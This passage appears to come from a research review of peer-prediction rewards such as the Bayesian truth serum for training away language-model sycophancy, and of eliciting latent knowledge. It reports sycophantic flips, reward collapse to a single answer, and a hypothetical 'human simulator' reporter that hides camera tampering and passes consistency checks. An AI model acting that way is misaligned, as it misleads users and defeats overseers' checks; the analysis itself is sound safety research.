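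In a group like this one, step 4 also removes the effect of how much more common "true" is than predicted. If the prediction in every response had been 37 percent, "true" would be only slightly more common than predicted, but the results after step 4 would be the same.

### Samples as agents

Each response counts as an agent, and its private signal is the answer the model actually favours on that run. The signals are independent draws from a distribution w, which the weights and the prompt determine.

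With probability λ, a response is sycophantic and gives the user's answer, v, regardless of its signal. The expected share of v in the group is therefore λ + (1 − λ)w(v), and the expected share of every other answer is multiplied by 1 − λ. Training aims to lower λ. This setup assumes λ is the same for every w, although a real model may give in more readily when it is less sure.

### Three theorems

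By the first theorem, when α is 1, a response scores best by predicting its honest estimate of how the others answer, whatever the group size. Under the prediction score alone, the best prediction would be slightly different, because a response's own answer makes up 1/64 of the actual share. If a response answers "true" and its honest estimate is that 70 percent of the others agree, its best prediction would be 70.5 percent. But its prediction also enters the group's average prediction, and a lower average raises its information score. With equal weights, the two effects cancel exactly. In a partly sycophantic group, the best prediction also accounts for the responses that follow the user.

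The second theorem is that, in a very large group, an honest response has a higher expected reward than a sycophantic one for any λ below 1, provided that predictions take λ into account. To see how this works in the claim-checking example, suppose the user insists that the claim is true, so v is "yes", but a response's own signal is "no".

| Chance that a peer follows the user (λ) | Information score for an honest "no" | Information score for following the user |
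|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.14 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| 0.5, but predictions ignore the user's influence | −0.55 | +0.15 |

The honest score stays the same in the first three rows because sycophantic peers reduce the actual share of "no" and its predicted share by the same factor. In the last row, the predictions describe an honest group, so the user's answer is more common than predicted and the serum rewards sycophancy.

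Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expect sycophancy to rise early in training, until the predictions catch up. It did rise early in four of the five runs with serum-based rewards on the true/false questions, but each setting was run only once, so this could be noise.

The third theorem applies Prelec's result on coordination. In a very large group, no answering rule that all the responses share earns a higher information score than honesty. When all the responses give the same answer and confidently predict that the others will too, their scores are equal and GRPO makes no update. Training therefore does not reward this state, but a model that reaches it will stay there.

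These results don't prove that training lowers λ. The second theorem ranks expected rewards but doesn't show that the optimizer follows that ranking. The ranking is also an average over the questions that the prior describes, so it can reverse on a single question. Mytsyk and colleagues give an example of a reversal in which the model already agrees with the user most of the time.

The results about sycophancy and coordination also hold only in the limit of an infinite group. Mytsyk and colleagues treat a group of 64 as an approximation of that limit and don't claim that the results are guaranteed at that size.

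Relabelling also remains a problem, since the reward does not distinguish honesty from its exact inverse. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that an instruction-tuned model starts near honesty and would have to pass through mixtures of the two that earn less reward to reach the inverse. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary chat model, but it gives no protection if the model starts nearer the inverse.

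### Predicting people, scoring samples

The experiment departs from the theory because the model predicts what percentage of "people on Earth" will say "true", but the serum compares this prediction with the model's own 64 answers. Mytsyk and colleagues chose the wording because a language model has no natural group of peers and learned from human text. They did not check how well the substitute works.

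The Bayesian truth serum could do badly as a training reward on questions that most people can answer. Suppose half the responses give in to the user by answering "false", and all of them predict that 90 percent of people will say "true", the correct answer. The information score is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for "true" and ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 for "false". The reward favours the sycophantic answer until training on the prediction score leads the model to predict its own samples, even if the prompt asks what people will say.

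The same gap can help when a question involves a popular myth. If the model predicts that most people believe the myth, but a smaller share of its own samples endorse it, the correct answer is surprisingly common.

### Results on SmolLM3

The main experiments used SmolLM3, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. Mytsyk and colleagues asked each test question with and without the user's remark and counted how often the answer changed. That rate fell from 23 to 4 percent. Accuracy with the remark rose from 80 to 93 percent, while accuracy without it fell from 97 to 95. The training prompt asked for an answer and a prediction, but the test prompt asked only for an answer, so the improvement carried over to a different prompt. With 100 test questions, a fall of 19 points is too large to be sampling error, but we can't tell from a single training run how much the result would vary between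 runs.

They also trained SmolLM3 with three published methods that use the correct answers:

| Method | Flips after training | Accuracy with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | 4% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic examples | 1% | 99% |
| Pinpoint tuning of selected attention heads | 3% | 96% |
| SMART, which searches over lines of reasoning | 17% | 78% |

The serum used about 80 times as much computation as synthetic examples or pinpoint tuning, because it generates 64 responses for every question. Training with the serum took about 15 hours, compared with less than three minutes for either of the other methods. Pinpoint tuning did not carry over to the other prompt, where accuracy fell by 12 points with the remark and 15 without it.

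Mytsyk and colleagues recommend the serum where computation is plentiful and labels are scarce, but their own data don't quite fit that description. Every user remark favours the wrong answer, so whoever wrote the remarks had to know the right one. A model that had merely learned to contradict users would also pass this test, since the user is never right. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which also uses GRPO to train away sycophancy, guards against this more directly. It combines a reward for resisting pressure with one for following the evidence in the prompt, including prompts where the evidence supports the opposite answer.

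Some of the flips may not be sycophancy. In one training group, the question was whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user claimed that the capital is Erdenet. All three responses printed in the paper conclude that Ulaanbaatar is the capital, then answer "false". Two of them call the user's claim incorrect just before answering. Mytsyk and colleagues read this as the model following the user against its own reasoning, but the model may have judged the user's claim instead of the question.

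Checking which questions the flips occur on could distinguish the two explanations. The remarks are always wrong, so a model that judges the remark will always say "false" and make mistakes only on questions whose correct answer is "true", whereas a sycophantic model will make mistakes on both kinds. The paper doesn't report the flips separately for the two kinds of question.

### Other models and longer conversations

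The same training did much less for most other models on the true/false questions:

| Model | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy with remark before | Accuracy with remark after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 33% | 33% | 63% | 78% |
| Phi-3 mini | 22% | 13% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 10% | 12% | 90% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 16% | 19% | 84% | 86% |

Flips barely changed for Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Llama's accuracy under pressure rose by 15 points, but its accuracy without the remark fell by 8. Qwen3 had little room to improve, while Gemma had room but its accuracy under pressure on the validation questions fell from 73 to 60 percent as training continued.

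Phi-3 improved only in a version that the researchers picked by hand, using the correct answers. Their automatic rule keeps the version with the fewest flips, and Phi-3 reached zero flips by giving the same answer to everything. The researchers therefore chose an earlier version that still worked. This shows that the full serum doesn't prevent collapse, and a developer without the correct answers might not notice when it happens.

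Mytsyk and colleagues also trained all five models on conversations in which a user pushes back over five turns. The average number of turns before SmolLM3 first gave in rose from 2.78 to 3.56. Better formatting explains part of this gain, because the test counts an unreadable answer as giving in, and the number of conversations containing an unreadable answer fell from 50 to 20 out of 200. All five models improved, three of them significantly. However, in two of the three kinds of conversation, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "false".

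### Which part of the score matters

The researchers trained SmolLM3 again with different weights on the parts of the reward to find out which part was responsible. They also tried rewarding correct answers directly.

| Reward | Flips after training | Accuracy with the remark | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, equal weight | 4% | 93% | 95% |
| Information score only | 47% | 49% | 95% |
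| Prediction score only | 9% | 89% | 95% |
| Prediction score counted twice | 2% | 94% | 96% |
| Information score counted twice | 9% | 90% | 95% |
| Correct answers | 5% | 95% | 97% |

Using the serum as the training reward worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, which is the strongest evidence that the group's reports can replace labels on questions like these.

Training on the information score alone failed. Under the training prompt, the model gave the same answer to every question. It never flipped, but it was right only 49 percent of the time. This is probably because the information score hardly trains the predictions. Once an answer is more common than predicted, training makes it more common still, while its predicted frequency stays too low. The model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* similarly learned to answer 0 to every problem, although it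 was rewarded for agreement.

Mytsyk and colleagues expected the prediction score alone to have little effect, since it doesn't depend on the answer. They can't explain why it worked nearly as well as the full serum. They suggest the prompt itself may help, because it promises the model a reward for surprisingly common answers. This seems unlikely, because two other runs with the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum used the same prompt and did not improve.

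Their other, more promising suggestion is that responses that agree with the majority may also make better predictions. Suppose 80 percent of a group says "true". A response that says "true" and predicts that 90 percent will say "true" has a prediction score of −0.04, while one that says "false" and predicts 20 percent scores −0.83. GRPO reinforces the whole response, including its answer, so the model learns to side with the majority. This happens only if predictions lean towards the response's own answer, which they don't always do. The three responses about Mongolia all said "false" but predicted that between 50 and 95 percent of people would say "true".

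### Why one peer mechanism worked and another didn't

Mytsyk and colleagues then replaced the serum with other peer-prediction rules. The randomized version of the robust serum keeps the group's total reward fixed, so agents can't raise it by coordinating.

| Mechanism | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy with the remark after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | 23% | 4% | 93% |
| Peer Truth Serum | 22% | 7% | 93% |
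| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 22% | 33% | 66% |
| Randomized robust version | 22% | 22% | 74% |

This is nearly the opposite of what the theory would suggest, since the robust serum has the strongest guarantee of honesty in a group of this size.

The failures help rule out the worry that almost any reward would have worked. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training on random rewards took one checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 13.5 to 80.0 percent. An earlier checkpoint, trained on the same responses and rewards, reached at most 9.5 percent. SmolLM3 evidently needed more than practice, since both robust runs failed with the same questions and group size as the successful ones.

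Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the successful rules work because they give extra reward to rarer answers. They argue that the robust serum instead rewards a response for matching a peer's, regardless of the answer, so it doesn't penalize a group that drifts towards the user's view. They call this a conjecture because it rests on four runs and one data set. The details of the rules give further reasons to doubt it.

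The Peer Truth Serum gave neither answer a premium during the first pass through the questions, because its published distribution started at 50 percent for each answer and the researchers updated it only after scoring a group. On a question's first appearance, a response therefore earned +0.5 for matching one peer and −0.5 otherwise, which is plain output agreement. Yet the flip rate on the validation questions fell at every check after the first, from 22 percent to 7 percent by the sixth, and four of those five falls came during the first pass. On the second pass, the rule favoured whichever answer had become more common since the question's previous appearance, so it tended to continue changes that output agreement had started.

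The robust serum, meanwhile, does reward surprise. If a share p of the peers says "true" and the reference response predicted y, the expected gain from saying "true" instead of "false" is

4δ(p − y)

where δ is the size of the shift that the rule applies to the prediction. "True" earns more exactly when it is more common than predicted, as under the original serum. The robust rule also pays a unanimous group more overall, but this makes no difference under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average.

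Noise is a better explanation for the failure, and Mytsyk and colleagues also mention it. The robust serum scores each response against only two others rather than the whole group. In the earlier group with 24 "true" responses, the original serum gives each of them +1.29 after step 4. The robust serum gives them only about +0.1 on average, because chance differences between peers dominate the scores.

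The Peer Truth Serum also relies on one peer, but on its first pass the gap in expected reward between responses can be much larger. If 80 percent of a group agrees, a majority response earns 0.6 more on average than a minority one. The robust serum's gap shrinks towards zero as predictions become accurate.

These results don't rule out the simpler explanation that rewarding agreement is enough. SmolLM3 already answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly under pressure, so the majority of its samples was probably right on most questions. The Peer Truth Serum rewarded the majority directly on its first pass, and the prediction score may have done so indirectly. Elsewhere, *CoRE* (2026) found that training on majority votes raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points over the untrained models across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks.

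Mytsyk and colleagues did not try a majority-vote reward against sycophancy and list it as an open question. The most informative comparison would use questions on which most of the 64 samples initially follow the user. On these questions, a majority-vote reward would make the sycophancy worse, while the truth serum should reduce it once the predictions match how often the samples follow the user.

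## Whether these scores draw out what a model knows

These scores are proven to reward an agent for reporting its private signal, but it isn't obvious what that signal is for a language model. Qiu and colleagues define it as the model's "personal answer", and Mytsyk and colleagues as the belief about the question that training left in the model. Nobody can check from outside whether a model's signal fits either definition. The proofs would also hold if the signal were a habit of speech or a forecast of what people would say.

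*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the difficulty. Asked what happens when you break a mirror, a model may answer "seven years of bad luck" because those words often come next in similar text. Asked whether the superstition is true, the same model may say no. Both answers accurately reflect something in the model. If several models tend to repeat the same superstitions, their answers predict one another well and earn high scores.

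### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people favour the sequences whose predicted videos look good. In some of those videos, the diamond appears safe only because someone has tampered with the camera. A predictor that forecasts such a video correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and its developers want to know about it.

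They could add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence. Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

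The two agree whenever the person is right. If the people who write the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it copies the mistakes.

Peer scores don't resolve the ambiguity. Suppose two models answer the diamond question for many videos. In 45 percent of cases the diamond is there and the video shows it, in another 45 percent the diamond is gone and the video shows that, and in the remaining 10 percent the diamond is gone but a tampered camera shows it in place. The questioner uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's scoring rule, which rewards the models when their answers match on the same video and penalizes them when their answers match on different videos.

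If both models always detect tampering and answer truthfully, they answer "there" for 45 percent of videos. Their answers always match on the same video and match on different videos with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, so each model's expected score is the difference, 0.495. If both instead give the answer a person would reach, they answer "there" for 55 percent of videos, and the expected score is again 0.495. Scoring by Shannon information or the determinant rule also gives the two strategies equal scores, although their answers are opposite on every tampered video.

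Now suppose that tampering is harder to spot. Each model notices it only 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, and never raises a false alarm. What a person would conclude from the video is as easy to work out as before. The expected scores are:

| | Peer says what it knows | Peer says what a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model says what it knows | 0.466 | 0.423 |
| Model says what a person would conclude | 0.423 | 0.495 |

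Both ways of answering are equilibria, but the one in which models simulate a person gives higher scores. Once more than three eighths of a model's peers simulate a person, the model scores better by doing the same. The person's likely conclusion acts like the shared cues discussed earlier, but is harder to notice because it is usually right.

The questioner can remove this advantage because she can watch the videos herself. If she compares answers only among videos that seem to show the diamond, human simulators always answer "there" and score 0, while models that report what they know score 0.19. Lu and colleagues used the same idea when they gave the predicting model a paper's abstract. But the models could then simulate somebody better informed than the questioner.

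Christiano and colleagues raise this objection to a similar proposal, in which an operator carries out a trick herself and then labels the videos that fool everyone else. Astral Codex Ten explains that a reporter could pass this test by working out what the operator knows, and would still not report tricks that no operator would think of. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can pass any set of consistency checks, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth.

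### Knowledge that no peer shares

Suppose one of the claim-checking models has found the answer to a yes-or-no question that is unrelated to anything its peers have seen. Given what the peers have seen, both answers are equally likely. If the model reports this answer instead of its check, a peer reports "yes" 70 percent of the time whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The reports match with probability 0.5 on the same claim and 0.5 on different claims, so the expected score is 0. The determinant is 0.35 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.35, which is also 0.

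Reporting the fact alongside the check scores 0.018 nats, exactly the same as reporting the check alone. If finding the fact takes any work, the model does better by not looking for it.

When the expert making the predictions is a language model, mentioning the fact can lower the score. Suppose the reporting model saw "yes", and the extra text misleads the expert into lowering its forecast of a peer's "yes" from 0.757 to 0.65. The expected loss is 0.027 nats, more than the average gain from the check.

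A model can still score higher by knowing more than its peers, even when they have only weak evidence about the same thing. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can help the expert predict less-informed targets, and the claim-checking example supports this. A model that knows for certain whether each claim is true has an expected score of 0.16 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule when its peer is an ordinary checker, twice what another ordinary checker would get. Measured by Shannon information, the model's score is 0.088 nats and the ordinary checker's is 0.018.

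However, a better-informed model can score lower for contradicting peers who have been fooled than for agreeing with them. In the vault example, if its peers never notice tampering, a model that always detects it scores 0.405 for reporting it and 0.495 for reporting what the video shows.

A well-informed model might instead predict the others' mistake, as in Qiu and colleagues' puzzle about the rolling circle. But then the information that helps the expert is which wrong answer the others will give, and a source that provided it without knowing the right answer would earn just as much.

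### How often models make the same mistakes

These calculations mostly assume that models' errors are independent given the truth. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on the multiple-choice answers behind two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection.

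Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would show. More capable models made more similar mistakes. When models served as judges, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real differences in accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for that.

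Newer models still make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found an average error correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, nine such judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The study counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

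Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent amounts to only 17 problems, and a few faulty answer keys could account for part of the gap.

An obvious remedy is to choose peers from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this helps less than one might hope. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

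p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation ρ of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With error rates of 20 percent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the predicted rate of shared false acceptances from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. The measured rate fell from 9.8 to only 8.9 percent, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly.

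The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers, but the probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated across models. Probing the models' internals therefore doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

Shared mistakes can reverse the advantage of knowing more. Suppose the claim-checkers' errors have Kohli's average correlation, 0.391, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the expected scores against an ordinary peer are:

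| | Errors are independent | Errors have a correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest checker | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Model that knows and reports the truth | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The ordinary checker now scores higher than the model that knows the truth, because the checker repeats its peer's mistakes as well as the peer's correct answers. More than 60 percent of the checker's score comes from the shared mistakes. The order reverses once the correlation exceeds about 0.24. Shannon information gives the same ranking, with 0.124 nats for the ordinary checker and 0.088 for the model that knows the truth.

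### Whether the models need to be strategic

Qiu and colleagues don't need Mytsyk and colleagues' assumption that each response is a strategic agent. If developers train a model on the scores, training reinforces the responses that score higher, even if the model never reasons about its score. An equilibrium is then a point where training can settle. This interpretation is more natural for language models, and it makes evidence about learning agents more relevant than evidence about rational ones.

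Training also weakens the guarantee. The theorems compare honesty with every other way of reporting a fixed signal, but training compares only the answers the model happens to produce. Training can also change the signal. A model rewarded for saying what people would conclude might eventually stop working out where the diamond is. It would then report its signal faithfully, but the signal would no longer contain the knowledge the developers wanted.

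If the questioner uses the scores only to evaluate finished models, the scores don't affect training. The incentives then matter only if a model knows how it will be scored and adjusts its answers accordingly. Otherwise the score measures only how much the answers have in common.

### Labels that a model can predict from one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply mutual prediction within a single model. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of examples, such as claims to be marked true or false. It searches for the labels that maximize

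α × Σᵢ log P( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples ) − number of contradictions

Here yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, P is the probability a pretrained model assigns to that label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Marking two different answers to the same math problem as true counts as a contradiction. Without the second term, the method almost always gave every example the same label on one of the tasks, which is another form of uninformative equilibrium.

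The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the total and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. They compared this with fine-tuning on labels from other sources:

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with the comparison labels | Comparison labels |
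|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing true answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | Correct answers |
| Checking school mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | Correct answers |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% | Crowd workers |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | Correct answers |

People were right only about 60 percent of the time on the blog posts, so the method drew out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

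The TruthfulQA result is encouraging for the problem of the two reporters, because the questions target popular misconceptions and a model that labelled answers by what people believe would have done badly. The method also has some protection against relabelling, because the pretrained model already predicts which kinds of statement people call "true". But Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's training data, so they can't rule out that it included the benchmark.

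The method failed when the correct labels depended on a feature the model had no reason to use. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The resulting labels were no more accurate than random guesses. Labelling the poems by whether they mentioned the sun would have been perfectly consistent, but so would labelling them by the model's own standard for a good poem. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can draw out only concepts that are salient to the model.

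*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows more generally that this method, debate between models and some other techniques all exactly or approximately maximize the joint probability of a model's answers. They succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. Such methods therefore favor the answers that are most probable together under the pretrained model, which aren't always true.

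Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this by adding distractions. Models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt described a character who agreed with one solution, picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all the methods sorted statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact by political leaning instead of correctness.

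The methods' confidence was also about as high on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues did not test Wen and colleagues' method itself, but they included a related method that uses less compute and that earlier work had found similarly accurate. Combining unsupervised methods with training on easy, labelled questions only partly solved these problems.

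### Better than approval, with some checking

Defenders of peer scores can reply that they should be compared with rewarding approval. If people watch the vault videos and reward the answers they agree with, a human simulator gets full marks, while a model that always reports tampering loses marks on 10 percent of the videos, however honest its peers are. Under peer scoring, honest answers score better in the harder version of the example as long as more than five eighths of the peers are honest, so a developer who starts with mostly honest models has some chance of keeping them honest.

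Robertson and Koyejo treat eliciting latent knowledge as a peer prediction problem, which has the practical advantage of not requiring access to a model's internals. To justify treating a model's answers as reports of its knowledge, they cite evidence that internal activations encode whether statements are true. That evidence supports the idea that models have knowledge to draw out, but it doesn't show that a model trained on peer scores will base its answers on that knowledge instead of on something else its peers share.

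Occasional checks can help the questioner find out whether the models are reporting what they know or simulating people. In the vault example, human simulators are wrong on 10 percent of the videos, so opening the vault after 30 randomly chosen videos would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false "there". Using checks to change the payments takes many more of them. If all the models were already simulating people, the questioner would have to check more than half of the videos for honest reports to earn more than simulation.

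Some checks don't require the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses consistent errors, as when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Human simulators would pass this test on the tampered videos, since a person who thinks the diamond is there will deny that it is gone.

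Opening the vault to check on the diamond also fails if the thief has left a fake that no inspector can recognize. Canavan and colleagues warn that when people can't obtain correct answers, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm. They recommend first testing such methods on questions with known answers where something more salient competes with the truth.
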